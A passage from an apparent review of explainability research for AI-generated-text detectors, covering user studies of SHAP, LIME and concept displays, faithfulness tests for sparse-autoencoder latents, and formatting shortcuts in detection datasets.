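The comparison is a little unfair to the two lowest-scoring displays. Ceteris-paribus profiles show how the output would change if one feature changed, which no question covered, and Kaufman and colleagues concede that the profiles were never meant to show feature importance. Still, an accused student mostly wants to know why the detector flagged the essay, and the low scores suggest that these two displays explain that poorly.

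Participants also said which parts of the displays had helped them most and least. Colour did best, with 186 people naming it as most helpful for understanding the model and 31 as least helpful, although users of both SHAP plots found red for positive contributions counterintuitive. The starting value did worst, with 16 people naming it as most helpful and 52 as least. This weakens the case for printing it on the chart, but none of the questions required anyone to check that the contributions add up to the score, which is what the starting value is for. It probably belongs on the chart in small type.

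### Why better understanding went with less trust

People who understood the loan model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28). The trust score combined five ratings, including whether participants would trust the model to decide on loans for themselves or others, and whether they thought it was accurate.

The likely reason is that they noticed the bias. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 0.63 points of trust per point of comprehension. Once the analysis accounts for perceived bias, the remaining link between comprehension and trust is 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

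Correlations like these don't establish causes, so Kaufman and colleagues ran three controlled experiments. They report the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

In one experiment, half the participants saw ordinary ceteris-paribus profiles, and the other half saw the same profiles with the model's output and each feature's size and direction spelled out when they moved the mouse over the graph. The more explicit version raised comprehension by 0.68 and perceived bias by 0.22, and lowered trust by 0.26.

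Another experiment kept the display the same and changed the model. One group saw the biased model, and the other saw a model trained to approve similar shares of men and women, and of older and younger applicants. The fairer model was slightly less accurate (79.0% against 81.4%), but participants rated it 0.33 lower on bias and 0.44 higher on trust. So whether understanding a model makes people distrust it depends on what they find. Perceived bias didn't fully match real bias, though, since some participants called the fairer model discriminatory just because its inputs included sex and age.

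In the remaining experiment, both groups saw the same biased model, and only the design of the display differed. One version was as plain as possible, without axes. The other added a ceteris-paribus graph for each feature when the viewer moved the mouse over it. The extra graphs lowered perceived bias by 0.27 and raised trust by 0.20, while comprehension hardly changed (−0.07).

An effect of 0.20 is small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random viewer of the busier version would trust the model more than a random viewer of the plain version about 56% of the time. But the addition that raised trust looks like extra transparency. A company that tested several designs and kept the one its customers found most reassuring could unintentionally choose the one that best hides the model's faults.

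Personal interest affected trust far more than design did. People trusted the model more when they thought it would give them a loan or rightly refuse them one. The combined effect was 1.26, nearly three times the effect of making the model fairer. None of these people had actually applied for a loan, so the results may be a poor guide to how a student accused of cheating, or an instructor who already suspects the student, would react to a detector's explanation.

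### Feeling informed

Kaufman and colleagues also asked people how well they had understood the model. Their answers correlated with their comprehension scores at only 0.33 (about 11% shared variation), so someone who reports understanding a display may well have misread it.

A newer idea is to have a language model explain the chart in words. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts, each with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The charts included two SHAP plots, a LIME chart, a biography with highlighted words and a heatmap of a circuit board. GPT-5.6 Sol generated each text from an image of the chart and some background about the task.

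After each chart, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood how the model worked and whether they trusted its prediction. With the text, the average rating for understanding rose by 0.35 points to 3.96, and the average rating for trust rose by 0.26 points to 4.01. Both ratings rose for all seven charts. An earlier run with 63 other people and texts by GPT-4o gave slightly larger gains, 0.43 for understanding and 0.30 for trust.

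Neither rating shows that anyone understood correctly, because no question had a right answer. Readers might have felt just as well informed if the text had said that a feature raised the risk of a heart attack when the chart showed that it lowered the risk. Higher trust, too, is an improvement only if the prediction is trustworthy. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the texts may have created an "illusion" of understanding, and they recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses. They also found that nearly all of the gain in trust went along with the gain in perceived understanding, but that would happen whether or not the understanding was real.

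The texts also did more than explain the charts. GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, and the text for the circuit board reported that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That improvement is a good reason to trust the system, but a reader could accept it without understanding the heatmap any better. A detector's explanation should keep any figures for overall accuracy clearly separate from the reasons for its verdict on one essay.

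The participants weren't typical non-specialists, since 59% said they used explainability tools at least once a week. People who used such tools less often gained more from the text, so the average may understate the effect on a general audience. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention checks, but their results were much the same as the full group's.

High ratings from beginners need particular caution. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), ten novices and ten experts used DashAI, a program for building models without writing code, to produce SHAP explanations and two other kinds. The novices were more satisfied with the explanations and more trusting, while the experts complained that the explanations were incomplete and lacked detail. With 20 people, the difference in satisfaction was not statistically significant at the usual level (p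 = 0.082). If the difference is real, the more satisfied group was also the one less able to see what was missing. The 80% success rate for SHAP is the share of people who completed the task of generating and analysing an explanation, and does not measure whether they understood it.

People with technical training also have this problem. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues gave LIME or SHAP charts to 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science. They asked 20 of them which of two cases had been harder. Fifteen said the earlier one, and one explained that by the later case it was clear how to use the charts. None of the 15 had answered the questions about the later case correctly.

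### Misleading scales and familiar names

Participants in Jalali and colleagues' study used charts to work out how a model sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high prices. Of the 22 who used SHAP, eight said in interviews that the inconsistent scaling of the bars had fooled them, because the software drew long bars even when every contribution was small. That count is not a measured error rate. All eight had improved their scores by the last part of the study, though they took longer. A misconduct panel seeing its first chart would not have had that practice. Jalali and colleagues recommend using fixed scales.

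SHAP users also scored lower on the case where the model was less certain (5.55, against 8.18 for the clearer case), while LIME users showed no significant drop. The comparison rests on two homes, so something else about the less certain one may have caused the difference. If the uncertainty did cause it, that would be worrying for detectors, because borderline verdicts are the most worth contesting.

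A small trial before the main study produced a finding more relevant to latents. Participants tended to answer from what a name such as "crime rate" suggested rather than from what the chart showed, so Jalali and colleagues renamed the features F1 to F5. An operator can't do the same for real users, who need to know what the features are.

Lawyers had trouble with charts too. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked experts on AI and data-protection law to assess explanations of why a bank refused credit to a fictional customer. They collected nine questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts generally found the explanations incomplete and hard to understand, and one interviewee reported trouble despite having "read a paper or two" on the subject.

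Some participants wanted written explanations instead. In comments on the SHAP plots for individual decisions, experts wrote that plain text would probably be easier for an ordinary customer to understand, and that they themselves usually understood text better than plots. One response to a rule-based explanation also asked for natural language. These are individual remarks, and the study did not test a text-only version against the plots. Together with the ratings collected by Truss and colleagues, they show that people like having text, but not that it helps them understand more. It seems sensible to add a written summary and keep the chart to show the size of each feature's contribution.

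One expert respondent thought a customer who doesn't understand the explanation can still use it to contest the decision, because it shows them where to ask further questions. An accused student could likewise use a detector's display to ask the university what an entry in the list means and why it counts against them.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

A stricter test is whether people can use an explanation to predict the model's behaviour. In the best-known example for sparse classifiers, from 2021, Wong and colleagues recruited untrained annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each task showed five features, with their weights, picked at random from those an image classifier used to recognise one kind of object. The annotator chose which of three photographs fitted the features best.

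Wong and colleagues didn't tell the annotators what the object was, so they had to rely on the features alone. An answer was right if it matched the photograph that the classifier scored as most likely to show the object, even when the classifier was wrong. Over 1,000 tasks, annotators were right 63% of the time for a classifier with a sparse final layer and 36% of the time for one with an ordinary dense layer, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

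If annotators either knew the answer or guessed, a score of 63% means they knew it in about 45% of the tasks. That is a real result for people with no training, but they were still far from reliably predicting what the classifier would do.

The dense classifier used 2,048 features, so any five explained little of its decision, whereas the sparse version used only 20 to 30 for each kind of object. The dense classifier's features may have been just as easy to read one at a time, so the experiment is better evidence for sparsity than for the readability of individual features. It also used the network's own features again, rather than latents.

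Jalali and colleagues found that people were better at predicting what their housing model would do after seeing explanations of its mistakes and of contrasting cases. Participants had to recognise a home's true price class and also predict that the model would get it wrong. The number who did both rose from 4 to 15 of the 24 LIME users and from 7 to 12 of the 22 SHAP users. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because participants answered the same questions about the same homes both times. Even so, a detector's display could easily include a few human-written texts that the detector wrongly flagged, with an explanation of each error.

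### Concept lists and sliders

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested sliders on concept bottleneck models, which are closely related to sparse-feature classifiers. Such a model estimates whether each concept on a fixed list is present, then works out its answer from those estimates alone. The main difference from latents is that people choose the concepts in advance and label examples of them for training. Each concept's name therefore describes what the model was trained to detect, although the model can still get a concept wrong.

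Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology judged ten skin images, with concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". In a separate study, 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of Blackjack, with concepts such as the total value of their cards. The model suggested a diagnosis or a move, which participants could follow or not. All the clinicians and 52 of the lay people had sliders for the concepts. The other 52 lay people saw either a plain list of concepts or no explanation.

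Only 23 of the 52 lay people and 7 of the 12 clinicians used the sliders. Most adjustments did not change the model's answer. Of the lay people's 243 adjustments, 29 changed the suggested move, and of the clinicians' 93, 14 changed the diagnosis. A display of log-odds might work better, because the score would move with every adjustment even when the verdict stayed the same.

In the games where lay people used the sliders, their moves matched the model's original suggestion 76.7% of the time and its final suggestion 83.3% of the time. Furby and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of trust. But people didn't choose the best move significantly more often when they used the sliders, so some of that trust was probably misplaced.

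The plain list of concepts helped more. With an accurate model, people who saw the list chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for people who saw only the suggestion. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The overall improvement was only just statistically significant.

The clinicians seemed to use the sliders more wisely. When they didn't use the sliders, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, although it was right about only 70% of the images. When they did, they agreed with its original suggestion 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders helped clinicians match their trust to the model's accuracy. However, the clinicians chose when to use the sliders, and may have done so mainly when the suggestion already looked wrong.

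At the end, everyone rated the quality of the explanations on a standard questionnaire that gives a score from 0 to 1. The highest average in the Blackjack study was 0.78, from people who saw the accurate model's list of concepts. People who saw the same model's suggestions with no explanation averaged 0.74. Since scores differed so little with and without an explanation, the questionnaire is not much use for choosing between two displays.

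Furby and colleagues made the lists scrollable so that people wouldn't face every concept at once, citing a finding by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) that people prefer to see 32 concepts or fewer. A complete list of the latents behind a verdict in Dugan and colleagues' detector would usually be longer than that. People may also be able to take in far fewer concepts than they are willing to look at.

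### From loan applications to latents

The findings about display format should also apply to latents, since people read the length of a bar the same way whatever it stands for. A detector's display should state the size and direction of each contribution and keep the scale fixed. Its builders should test it with questions that have right answers.

Kaufman and colleagues' comprehension test would overstate how well people understood a display of latents. Everyone in their study already knew what "age" and "hours per week" meant. A participant asked to name the strongest latent could copy out a misleading label, such as the one about declining personal questions, and get the point without knowing what the detector had responded to. Jalali and colleagues noticed that people answered from the name and not the chart. That habit does little harm when the name is accurate, but when a latent's label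 is misleading, it would lead people to argue about the wrong thing.

Bias would also be harder to spot. Participants could object to the loan model because the word "sex" was on the chart. Suppose a detector counts certain simple connecting phrases as evidence of AI, and people writing in a second language use them more often. The feature would probably be labelled something like "simple connecting phrases", and someone looking at one essay would have no reason to call that unfair. Understanding the biased loan model lowered participants' trust in it, but viewers might read the detector's chart perfectly and trust it no less.

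Applicants can also check their own data. Someone who works 40 hours a week will notice if the chart shows 14, but no student can tell whether an activation of 2.4 is right. Highlighting words partly makes up for this, because the student can at least see which words activated the latent. Of the seven charts that Truss and colleagues tested, the biography with highlighted words got the highest average rating for understanding, 4.26 out of 5 across both conditions. This is a self-rating of a single chart, but that chart is the closest of the seven to what a detector would show.

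There is little direct evidence of how well non-specialists understand latents. Kerrigan and colleagues let five doctoral students explore SAEfarer freely for half an hour and then asked for feedback, but did not score whether the students had interpreted the latents correctly. Some students doubted the quality of the SAE itself. Chiaburu and colleagues did measure understanding in their test with bird photographs, but only of two latents on their own, not of a classifier's decision.

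*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) comes closer. It presents an image classifier whose concepts originate in an SAE, and it reports a human evaluation in support of the classifier's interpretability. But the classifier doesn't use the latents' activations. Language models turn the latents into written concepts and discard the poor ones, and the classifier describes each image as a combination of the remaining phrases. Even if people understood those phrases, that would not show that they can understand the latents the phrases came from.

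In a fair test for a detector, adapted from Wong and colleagues, lay people would see a flagged text with its top latents, then two edited versions, and say which one the detector would score lower. A second group would see the same display with the labels shuffled among the latents. If both groups did equally well, the labels would not be helping people predict the detector's scores.

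## Does the display match what the classifier computes?

People can read every bar on a chart correctly and still be misinformed if the chart is wrong about the classifier. With a linear classifier, the contributions themselves are rarely the problem, because the display shows the same products of weight and activation that the classifier adds up, with no estimation. The display can still mislead by leaving out latents, describing them badly, measuring from the wrong baseline or drawing correct numbers in a way that people misread, and each of these faults needs its own test.

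| Fault | Example in the invented peer review | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The list leaves out the "I" latent, the only strong evidence for a human author | Remove the listed latents from the sum, then keep only those |
| Label | The latent labelled "the word thorough" responds only to certain stock phrases | Edit the text as the label suggests and rescore it |
| Baseline | The chart starts at the average score but measures its bars from zero | Set a latent to the stated baseline and rerun the classifier |
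| Drawing | A long highlighted word looks more important than a short one | Ask people to read the contributions back from the display |

Passing all four tests would show that the display matches the classifier, but not that the latents accurately describe the network they come from.

### Checking the sum and the baseline

The quickest check is that the starting value, the listed contributions and the remainder add up to the score. If a programmer started the invented review's chart at the average score of −0.29 but kept the bars measured from zero, the total would be 1.61 instead of 1.5, or 83% instead of 82%. Few people would notice such a small difference, so the software should run this check on every text.

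Adding up the bars can't catch every mistake, because any baseline gives the right total if it is used consistently. The auditor therefore also has to change one latent and rerun the classifier. Setting the "I" latent to zero raises the score from 1.5 to 2.4, so a bar of −0.9 is correct if the display says it measures from zero. Setting the latent to its average activation of 1.0 leaves the score unchanged, so a display that measures from the average should show no bar. The operator should also publish the averages and describe the reviews used to compute them, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation with a different set of reviews.

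Rerunning the classifier also catches scaling errors. Dugan and colleagues rescale the activations for training, then fold the scaling into the saved weights so that the finished detector works on raw activations. A display that multiplied the saved weights by rescaled activations would apply the scaling twice. If rescaling halved the clarification latent's activation, its bar would show +0.6 instead of +1.2.

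### Removing the listed latents, or keeping only those

The standard measures of omission come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. They removed words from a text, but the same definitions work for latents. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class, and let $R$ be the set of latents in the display:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } R)$$

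$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(\text{only } R)$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the probability drops when the shown latents are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it drops when only the shown latents are kept, so lower is better, despite the name.

In the invented review, removing the four named latents leaves only the starting value of −0.4 and the remainder of +0.2. The score falls to −0.2 and the probability drops from 82% to 45%, so comprehensiveness is 37 percentage points. Keeping only the four latents and the starting value gives a score of 1.3 and a probability of 79%, so sufficiency is 3 points. With a 50% cut-off, the four latents alone produce the same verdict as the full classifier, and removing them changes it.

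The results depend on how many latents the display shows. This table adds them in order of size:

| Latents shown | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | 24 points | 13 points |
| + sentence opening with "I" | 5 points | 34 points |
| + "thorough" | 22 points | 15 points |
| + bold heading | 37 points | 3 points |

Adding the "I" latent to the list makes both measures worse, because that latent counts against the verdict. A display that listed only the other three would have a comprehensiveness of 57 points and a sufficiency of −8, since the classifier gives 90% with those three alone. By the usual reading, this one-sided list scores better on both measures than the list that includes "I". An auditor should therefore look for a sufficiency near zero and treat a negative value as the same kind of fault as a positive one.

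Neither measure detects contributions that cancel out within the remainder. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) avoids this problem by counting how many concepts a classifier needs, on average, to cover a chosen share of the total absolute contribution. If the count is 40 and the display shows five, the display leaves out many of the concepts needed to reach that share.

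Near 0 and 1, probabilities can barely change even when the log-odds change a lot, so an auditor should compute both measures in log-odds as well. For a linear classifier, comprehensiveness in log-odds is the sum of the shown contributions, which is 1.7 in the invented review. Sufficiency is the remainder, so a display that prints the remainder already includes the test result.

Some researchers divide these log-odds figures by the size of the full score. The review's comprehensiveness is then 1.7 / 1.5 = 1.13, which is valid even though it exceeds 1. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, explain that removing latents can change a score by more than its original size, and that a subset of latents can score higher than the full set.

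They applied the measures to SAE latents feeding a linear classifier of photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Using only the ten latents that contributed most, the classifier chose the same category as it did with all of them for 62% to 88% of images, depending on the vision network. Without those ten, it still did so for 26% to 48%. So for many images the top ten were enough but not necessary, because other latents supported the same answer.

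The same can happen with an AI-text detector. In the GPT-4o review that Dugan and colleagues' detector scored at 82%, the seven largest contributions towards AI add up to 1.34. Removing all seven would leave the score at about 54%, still above a 50% cut-off, so a reviewer could refute every reason in a seven-item list and still be flagged.

A random ranking of words is also a useful baseline. DeYoung and colleagues compared each method with one, averaging scores over displays of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. On film reviews, the explanation tool LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, while the random ranking had 0.058 and 0.330. Another method, which ranked words by the model's attention weights, agreed better than LIME with the words that people had marked as evidence (0.417 against 0.280 on a scale up to 1), but it was less faithful, with a comprehensiveness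 of only 0.129.

DeYoung and colleagues don't claim that these measures are the best possible. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still uses them because, in an earlier comparison with four other measures, they favoured more faithful explanations and took little compute. But a developer can game them. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), a change to the procedure raised LIME's comprehensiveness on one dataset from 0.16 to 0.66 while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 58.2. The same change raised the comprehensiveness of a random ranking from 0.05 to 0.65, so the high score did not reflect the quality of the explanation. This is harder to do when an auditor removes latents directly from a fixed weighted sum, because the effect of each removal is known in advance.

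### The top features against the rest

An auditor who sees one list for the whole classifier needs to know whether those features account for its accuracy. Wong and colleagues got a clear answer for film-review sentiment, where the top five features kept all of the sparse classifier's accuracy but left the dense one close to guessing. Their results on other tasks, given here as percentages of correct answers, were more mixed:

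| Task (features kept) | Dense: all | Dense: top | Dense: rest | Sparse: all | Sparse: top | Sparse: rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (5) | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |
| Toxic comments (5) | 83.3 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 82.5 | 82.3 | 50.0 |
| Obscene comments (5) | 80.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 77.3 | 72.4 | 50.0 |
| ImageNet (10) | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
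| ImageNet, robust network (10) | 61.2 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 60.0 | 45.8 | 19.8 |
| Ten kinds of scene (10) | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |

On ImageNet, the dense classifier's top ten features reached 58.5% accuracy, far better than guessing among 1,000 categories, but the remaining features alone did almost as well. A list of the top ten would be informative but would leave out a second set of features that does nearly the same job. The dense scene classifier is an even clearer example. Its top ten features matched its full accuracy, so the list passes the sufficiency test, yet the other features reached 81.2% on their own.

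Even when a classifier is sparse, an operator can't assume that its top ten features account for all of its behaviour. The "robust" network was trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to images. The accuracy of its sparse classifier fell from 60.0% to 45.8% when it could use only the top ten features.

The figures of exactly 50% probably mean that the cut-down classifier gave every comment the same answer, which can happen when removing features pushes all the scores to one side of the cut-off. The remaining features might still rank comments usefully if someone refitted the starting value. So the test shows that the classifier as built depends on the removed features, but it does not show that the others are uninformative.

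Equal accuracy also doesn't prove that two classifiers make the same decisions, since both can score 90% and be wrong about different texts. Zhu and Luo measured how often the shortened classifier agrees with the full one, which is more relevant for a display.

The filtered versions of Dugan and colleagues' peer-review detector give non-zero weight to between 71 and 156 latents. On average, 50 to 116 of these are active in a review. A list of ten would leave out 61 latents even for the sparsest version, so the detector's operator would need to run the top-k test before presenting the list as a summary. In a separate test on whole documents, Dugan and colleagues found their lists of latents relatively complete, though they don't consider the result definitive proof.

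A list for a whole dataset can also omit rare latents, such as "thorough", because their average effect is small. Le Bail and colleagues therefore report a second average, taken only over the texts where the latent is active. An auditor who ranked latents by the overall average alone might miss one that determines the result in 1% of cases.

### Rewriting a text to test a label

None of these tests checks the labels, so a label can be completely wrong even when the contribution shown beside it is exact. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), but its automatically written label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

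Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis to be tested on new examples that fit it and near misses that don't. The right edit depends on the label. Replacing "thorough" with "careful" should switch off a latent that responds to the word "thorough", but not one that responds to praise for a paper. In the invented review, switching the latent off would lower the score from 1.5 to 0.7, and the predicted probability from 82% to 67%. If the score barely moves after the edit, the label may be wrong, or the word may occur elsewhere in the review.

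Dugan and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 500 human and 500 AI texts from each of two collections, the peer reviews and the mixed general texts of the COLING dataset. For each text, they picked up to 50 latents that contributed to the score. They gave a language model one latent's description at a time and had it rewrite the text to remove only what the description covered. They then compared the change in the detector's score with the latent's stated contribution, averaging both over the texts where they tested that latent.

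The table shows the results without and with the filter that keeps only latents whose labels have a simulation score of at least 0.7. The correlation compares the ranking of latents by stated contribution with their ranking by the effect of the rewrite. "Same sign" is the share of latents whose stated contribution and rewrite effect were in the same direction. Guessing would give about 50%. The last two columns show how much the activations changed, in units of a latent's average activation in the training texts.

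| Texts and version | Correlation | Same sign | Change in target | Change in other latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, standard | 0.76 → 0.81 | 92% → 89% | 0.55 → 0.63 | 0.12 → 0.07 |
| Peer reviews, adapted SAE | 0.74 → 0.80 | 91% → 92% | 0.43 → 0.55 | 0.19 → 0.12 |
| Peer reviews, adapted network | 0.69 → 0.80 | 94% → 99% | 0.41 → 0.74 | 0.16 → 0.14 |
| Mixed texts, standard | 0.36 → 0.41 | 65% → 60% | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.17 → 0.12 |
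| Mixed texts, adapted SAE | 0.52 → 0.54 | 73% → 81% | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.23 → 0.14 |
| Mixed texts, adapted network | 0.54 → 0.62 | 69% → 73% | 0.25 → 0.63 | 0.22 → 0.27 |

On peer reviews, the labels predicted well what would change the score, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.81. On mixed texts, the correlations were only 0.36 to 0.62. The filter raised the correlation in all six cases, most for the adapted network, but it didn't always improve the agreement in sign. For the standard version on mixed texts, that agreement fell to 60%, so the rewrite moved the score in the wrong direction for two latents in five.

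Even among latents that passed the filter, the correlation was higher for those with better labels. For the adapted network on peer reviews, it was 0.78 among latents with the lowest simulation scores and 0.87 among those with the highest.

Some of the failures on mixed texts occur because the rewrites leave the labelled feature in place. Dugan and colleagues point out that many of the most common latents in these texts respond to punctuation or the ends of sentences, which a rewrite can rarely remove. One latent, labelled "punctuation marks like periods and apostrophes", had a stated contribution of +0.37, but the rewrites changed its activation by only 0.01, so they barely tested the label.

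A high correlation also doesn't mean that a latent's stated contribution equals the effect of the rewrite. Dugan and colleagues write that the two would be exactly equal if the explanation were faithful, but a rank correlation only tests whether they put latents in the same order. For a latent that responds to the word "paper" in reviews, they were almost equal, at −0.22 and −0.23. For one that responds to first-person pronouns, the stated contribution was −0.05 and the effect of the rewrite was −0.46.

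The likely reason is that rewriting a sentence also changes other latents. Each may change only a little, but with 50 or more active in a review, the changes add up. The rewriting model may also add its own style. If the detector scores that style as more AI-like, every rewrite will push the score towards AI, whichever latent it targets. Rewriting the same texts without targeting any latent would measure this effect.

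Dugan and colleagues also left out latents with very small contributions, those they had tested in fewer than ten texts, and a few whose descriptions couldn't guide an edit. These exclusions make sense for the experiment, but they mean the published correlations don't cover some latents that a real display might include.

If a phrase's contribution is shown as +0.8, that is exactly what it added to the sum, but removing the phrase would lower the score by 0.8 only if the edit left every other latent unchanged. For someone contesting a verdict, the direction and rough rank of a contribution are therefore more reliable than its size for predicting how an edit would change the score.

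### Edits that confirmed a reading

Edits can also show that a surprising explanation is right. Wong and colleagues examined two classifiers of toxic comments, both based on BERT, an older language model. Researchers already knew that the first, Toxic-BERT, treated mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity. Its successor, Debiased-BERT, was trained to reduce that bias.

Wong and colleagues gave Toxic-BERT and Debiased-BERT sparse final layers and drew word clouds for the features each classifier used. In Toxic-BERT, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the word clouds for features that counted towards toxicity. In Debiased-BERT, such words no longer appeared as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the word clouds for features that counted against it. The retraining seemed to have reversed the bias rather than removed it.

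To check this, they added the word "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences that the sparse version of Debiased-BERT had classified correctly. This changed the verdict to non-toxic for 74.4% of them. Adding the word doesn't make a sentence less toxic, so the result confirmed what the word clouds suggested. The same edit changed 62.2% of verdicts in the original dense version, where the problem had not been easy to see from the features with the largest weights.

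The changes in score may have been small. In the three examples Wong and colleagues print, the scores started at 0.51 or 0.52, just above the cut-off of 0.5, and fell to between 0.45 and 0.49. Adding any unrelated word to an insult might lower its score a little, so a comparison with a neutral word such as "chemistry" would help.

They also used edits to test a sentiment classifier. They picked a feature that was active on a positive word and replaced that word with one that activated the same feature in the negative direction. This reversed the prediction 73.1% of the time for the sparse classifier and 52.2% for the dense one. Some of the swaps are weak evidence about the feature. For example, changing "something likable" to "something irritating" should change the prediction of any good sentiment classifier, whichever features it uses.

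The image edits are more convincing because they add something that shouldn't matter. Annotators had noticed that one feature used to recognise baseball players responded to chain-link fences, and that one used to recognise snorkels responded to water. Adding a fence to unrelated photographs made the sparse classifier choose "baseball player", and adding water made it choose "snorkel".

Wong and colleagues also tested explanations of errors. For over 30% of the sparse ImageNet classifier's mistakes, setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer. They showed people the misclassified photographs with a picture of the responsible feature, without revealing either category. People said the feature matched the photograph 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature. This test checks the picture the way an edit checks a label, and it would also work for essays that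 a detector wrongly flags. People could judge whether the description of an essay's strongest latent fits the highlighted words better than a random description does.

### Reading the numbers back

A display fails if people read different values from it than the builder put in. Software can check that the bars are in proportion and use the same scale for every text. But a correctly drawn display can still give a wrong impression, so it also needs to be tested with people.

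Lay readers can misjudge how much a highlighted word mattered to a model. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) reports several studies in which lay people rated the importance of each highlighted word. Word length, sentence length, the other highlights in the sentence and practice all affected their ratings. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), by Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, reports a later experiment in which marking the words next to a word changed how important people thought it was.

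In the invented review, "I" contributes −0.9 and "thorough" +0.8, so an accurate display gives "I" a slightly stronger colour. But "thorough" is seven letters longer. A builder could show people the highlighted review, ask which word mattered more, and then repeat the question with the colours swapped. If most people chose "thorough" both times, they would be responding to its length.

The 2022 studies also tested two methods that could correct for the biases caused by word length and practice. But if a builder adjusted the colours this way, they would no longer correspond directly to the contributions, and anyone comparing them with a key would get the wrong numbers. Printing the contribution next to the highlighted word seems simpler, and it lets people check their impression.

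### Formatting shortcuts in the peer-review detector

A display can pass every one of these tests and reveal that the classifier relies on something dubious. Dugan and colleagues' peer-review detectors are almost perfectly accurate on reviews like those in their training data, which they take as a sign that the dataset contains accidental clues. Among the strongest latents in the adapted-network version are several that respond to formatting:

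| Latent responds to | Average contribution | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colons after bold headings | +0.67 | 11 | 54,293 |
| Numbered items in parentheses | +0.90 | 21 | 27,425 |
| Opening square brackets | +0.61 | 7 | 22,541 |
| Closing parenthesis and full stop | −0.75 | 45,779 | 30 |

The last two columns show the number of reviews in which each latent is active. The first row comes from the detector for GPT-4o reviews and the next two from the detector for Llama reviews. The latent in the last row is a sign of a human author. None of these latents is related to the quality or content of a review.

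Dugan and colleagues had tried to make formatting less useful by putting the same kind of bold heading above each field of a peer review, such as the summary or the list of questions, in both human and AI reviews. The latent for bold headings was still one of the strongest, presumably because the AI models added their own headings inside the fields.

Researchers disagree about whether such latents should count. Dugan and colleagues argue that there is a good case for using a formatting habit if it appears consistently in AI text across different settings. They say Kantamneni and colleagues take the opposite view, that developers should remove all formatting features. But the main text of the Kantamneni paper describes only the full-stop latent as a likely spurious correlation, and only in one dataset.

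*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) gives some support for treating formatting as a real sign of AI writing. It traces habits such as the overuse of dashes to the large amount of Markdown, a simple formatting language, in the text that language models learn from. If so, these habits come from the models and should appear wherever people use those models.

The opposing evidence is stronger, at least for existing datasets. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, studied collections of scientific papers in which the human texts still had the line breaks from their original PDF files, while the AI texts were single blocks. Line breaks and three other formatting features separated the two groups almost perfectly (AUC 0.996). To test whether detectors used line breaks, the researchers changed only the line breaks in AI-written abstracts. This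 reversed 20% to 27% of one public detector's correct decisions.

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by explaining detectors' errors. The features that worked best on familiar data were also the most sensitive to changes in subject, formatting and length. It argues that a detector's output should not count as forensic proof of misconduct.

Whether a detector should use a formatting feature depends on where the formatting comes from. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that human texts in the COLING dataset often have spaces before commas, probably because of how someone processed them, while GPT-4o put double line breaks in almost every text it wrote. A detector should not treat the spaces as evidence of human writing. The double line breaks are a habit of GPT-4o, so a detector could reasonably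 use them, although they disappear when someone pastes the text into a form that removes blank lines.

A list of latents can't show which sort a clue is, since both sorts would appear as accurate contributions with accurate labels. Someone has to check how the texts were collected, or give human and AI texts the same formatting and see whether the detector still works. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy standardised the formatting before training, the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar texts shrank from 0.32 to 0.22. For detectors trained on the flawed collections, the F1 score on unfamiliar texts without formatting clues rose from 0.33 to 0.65.

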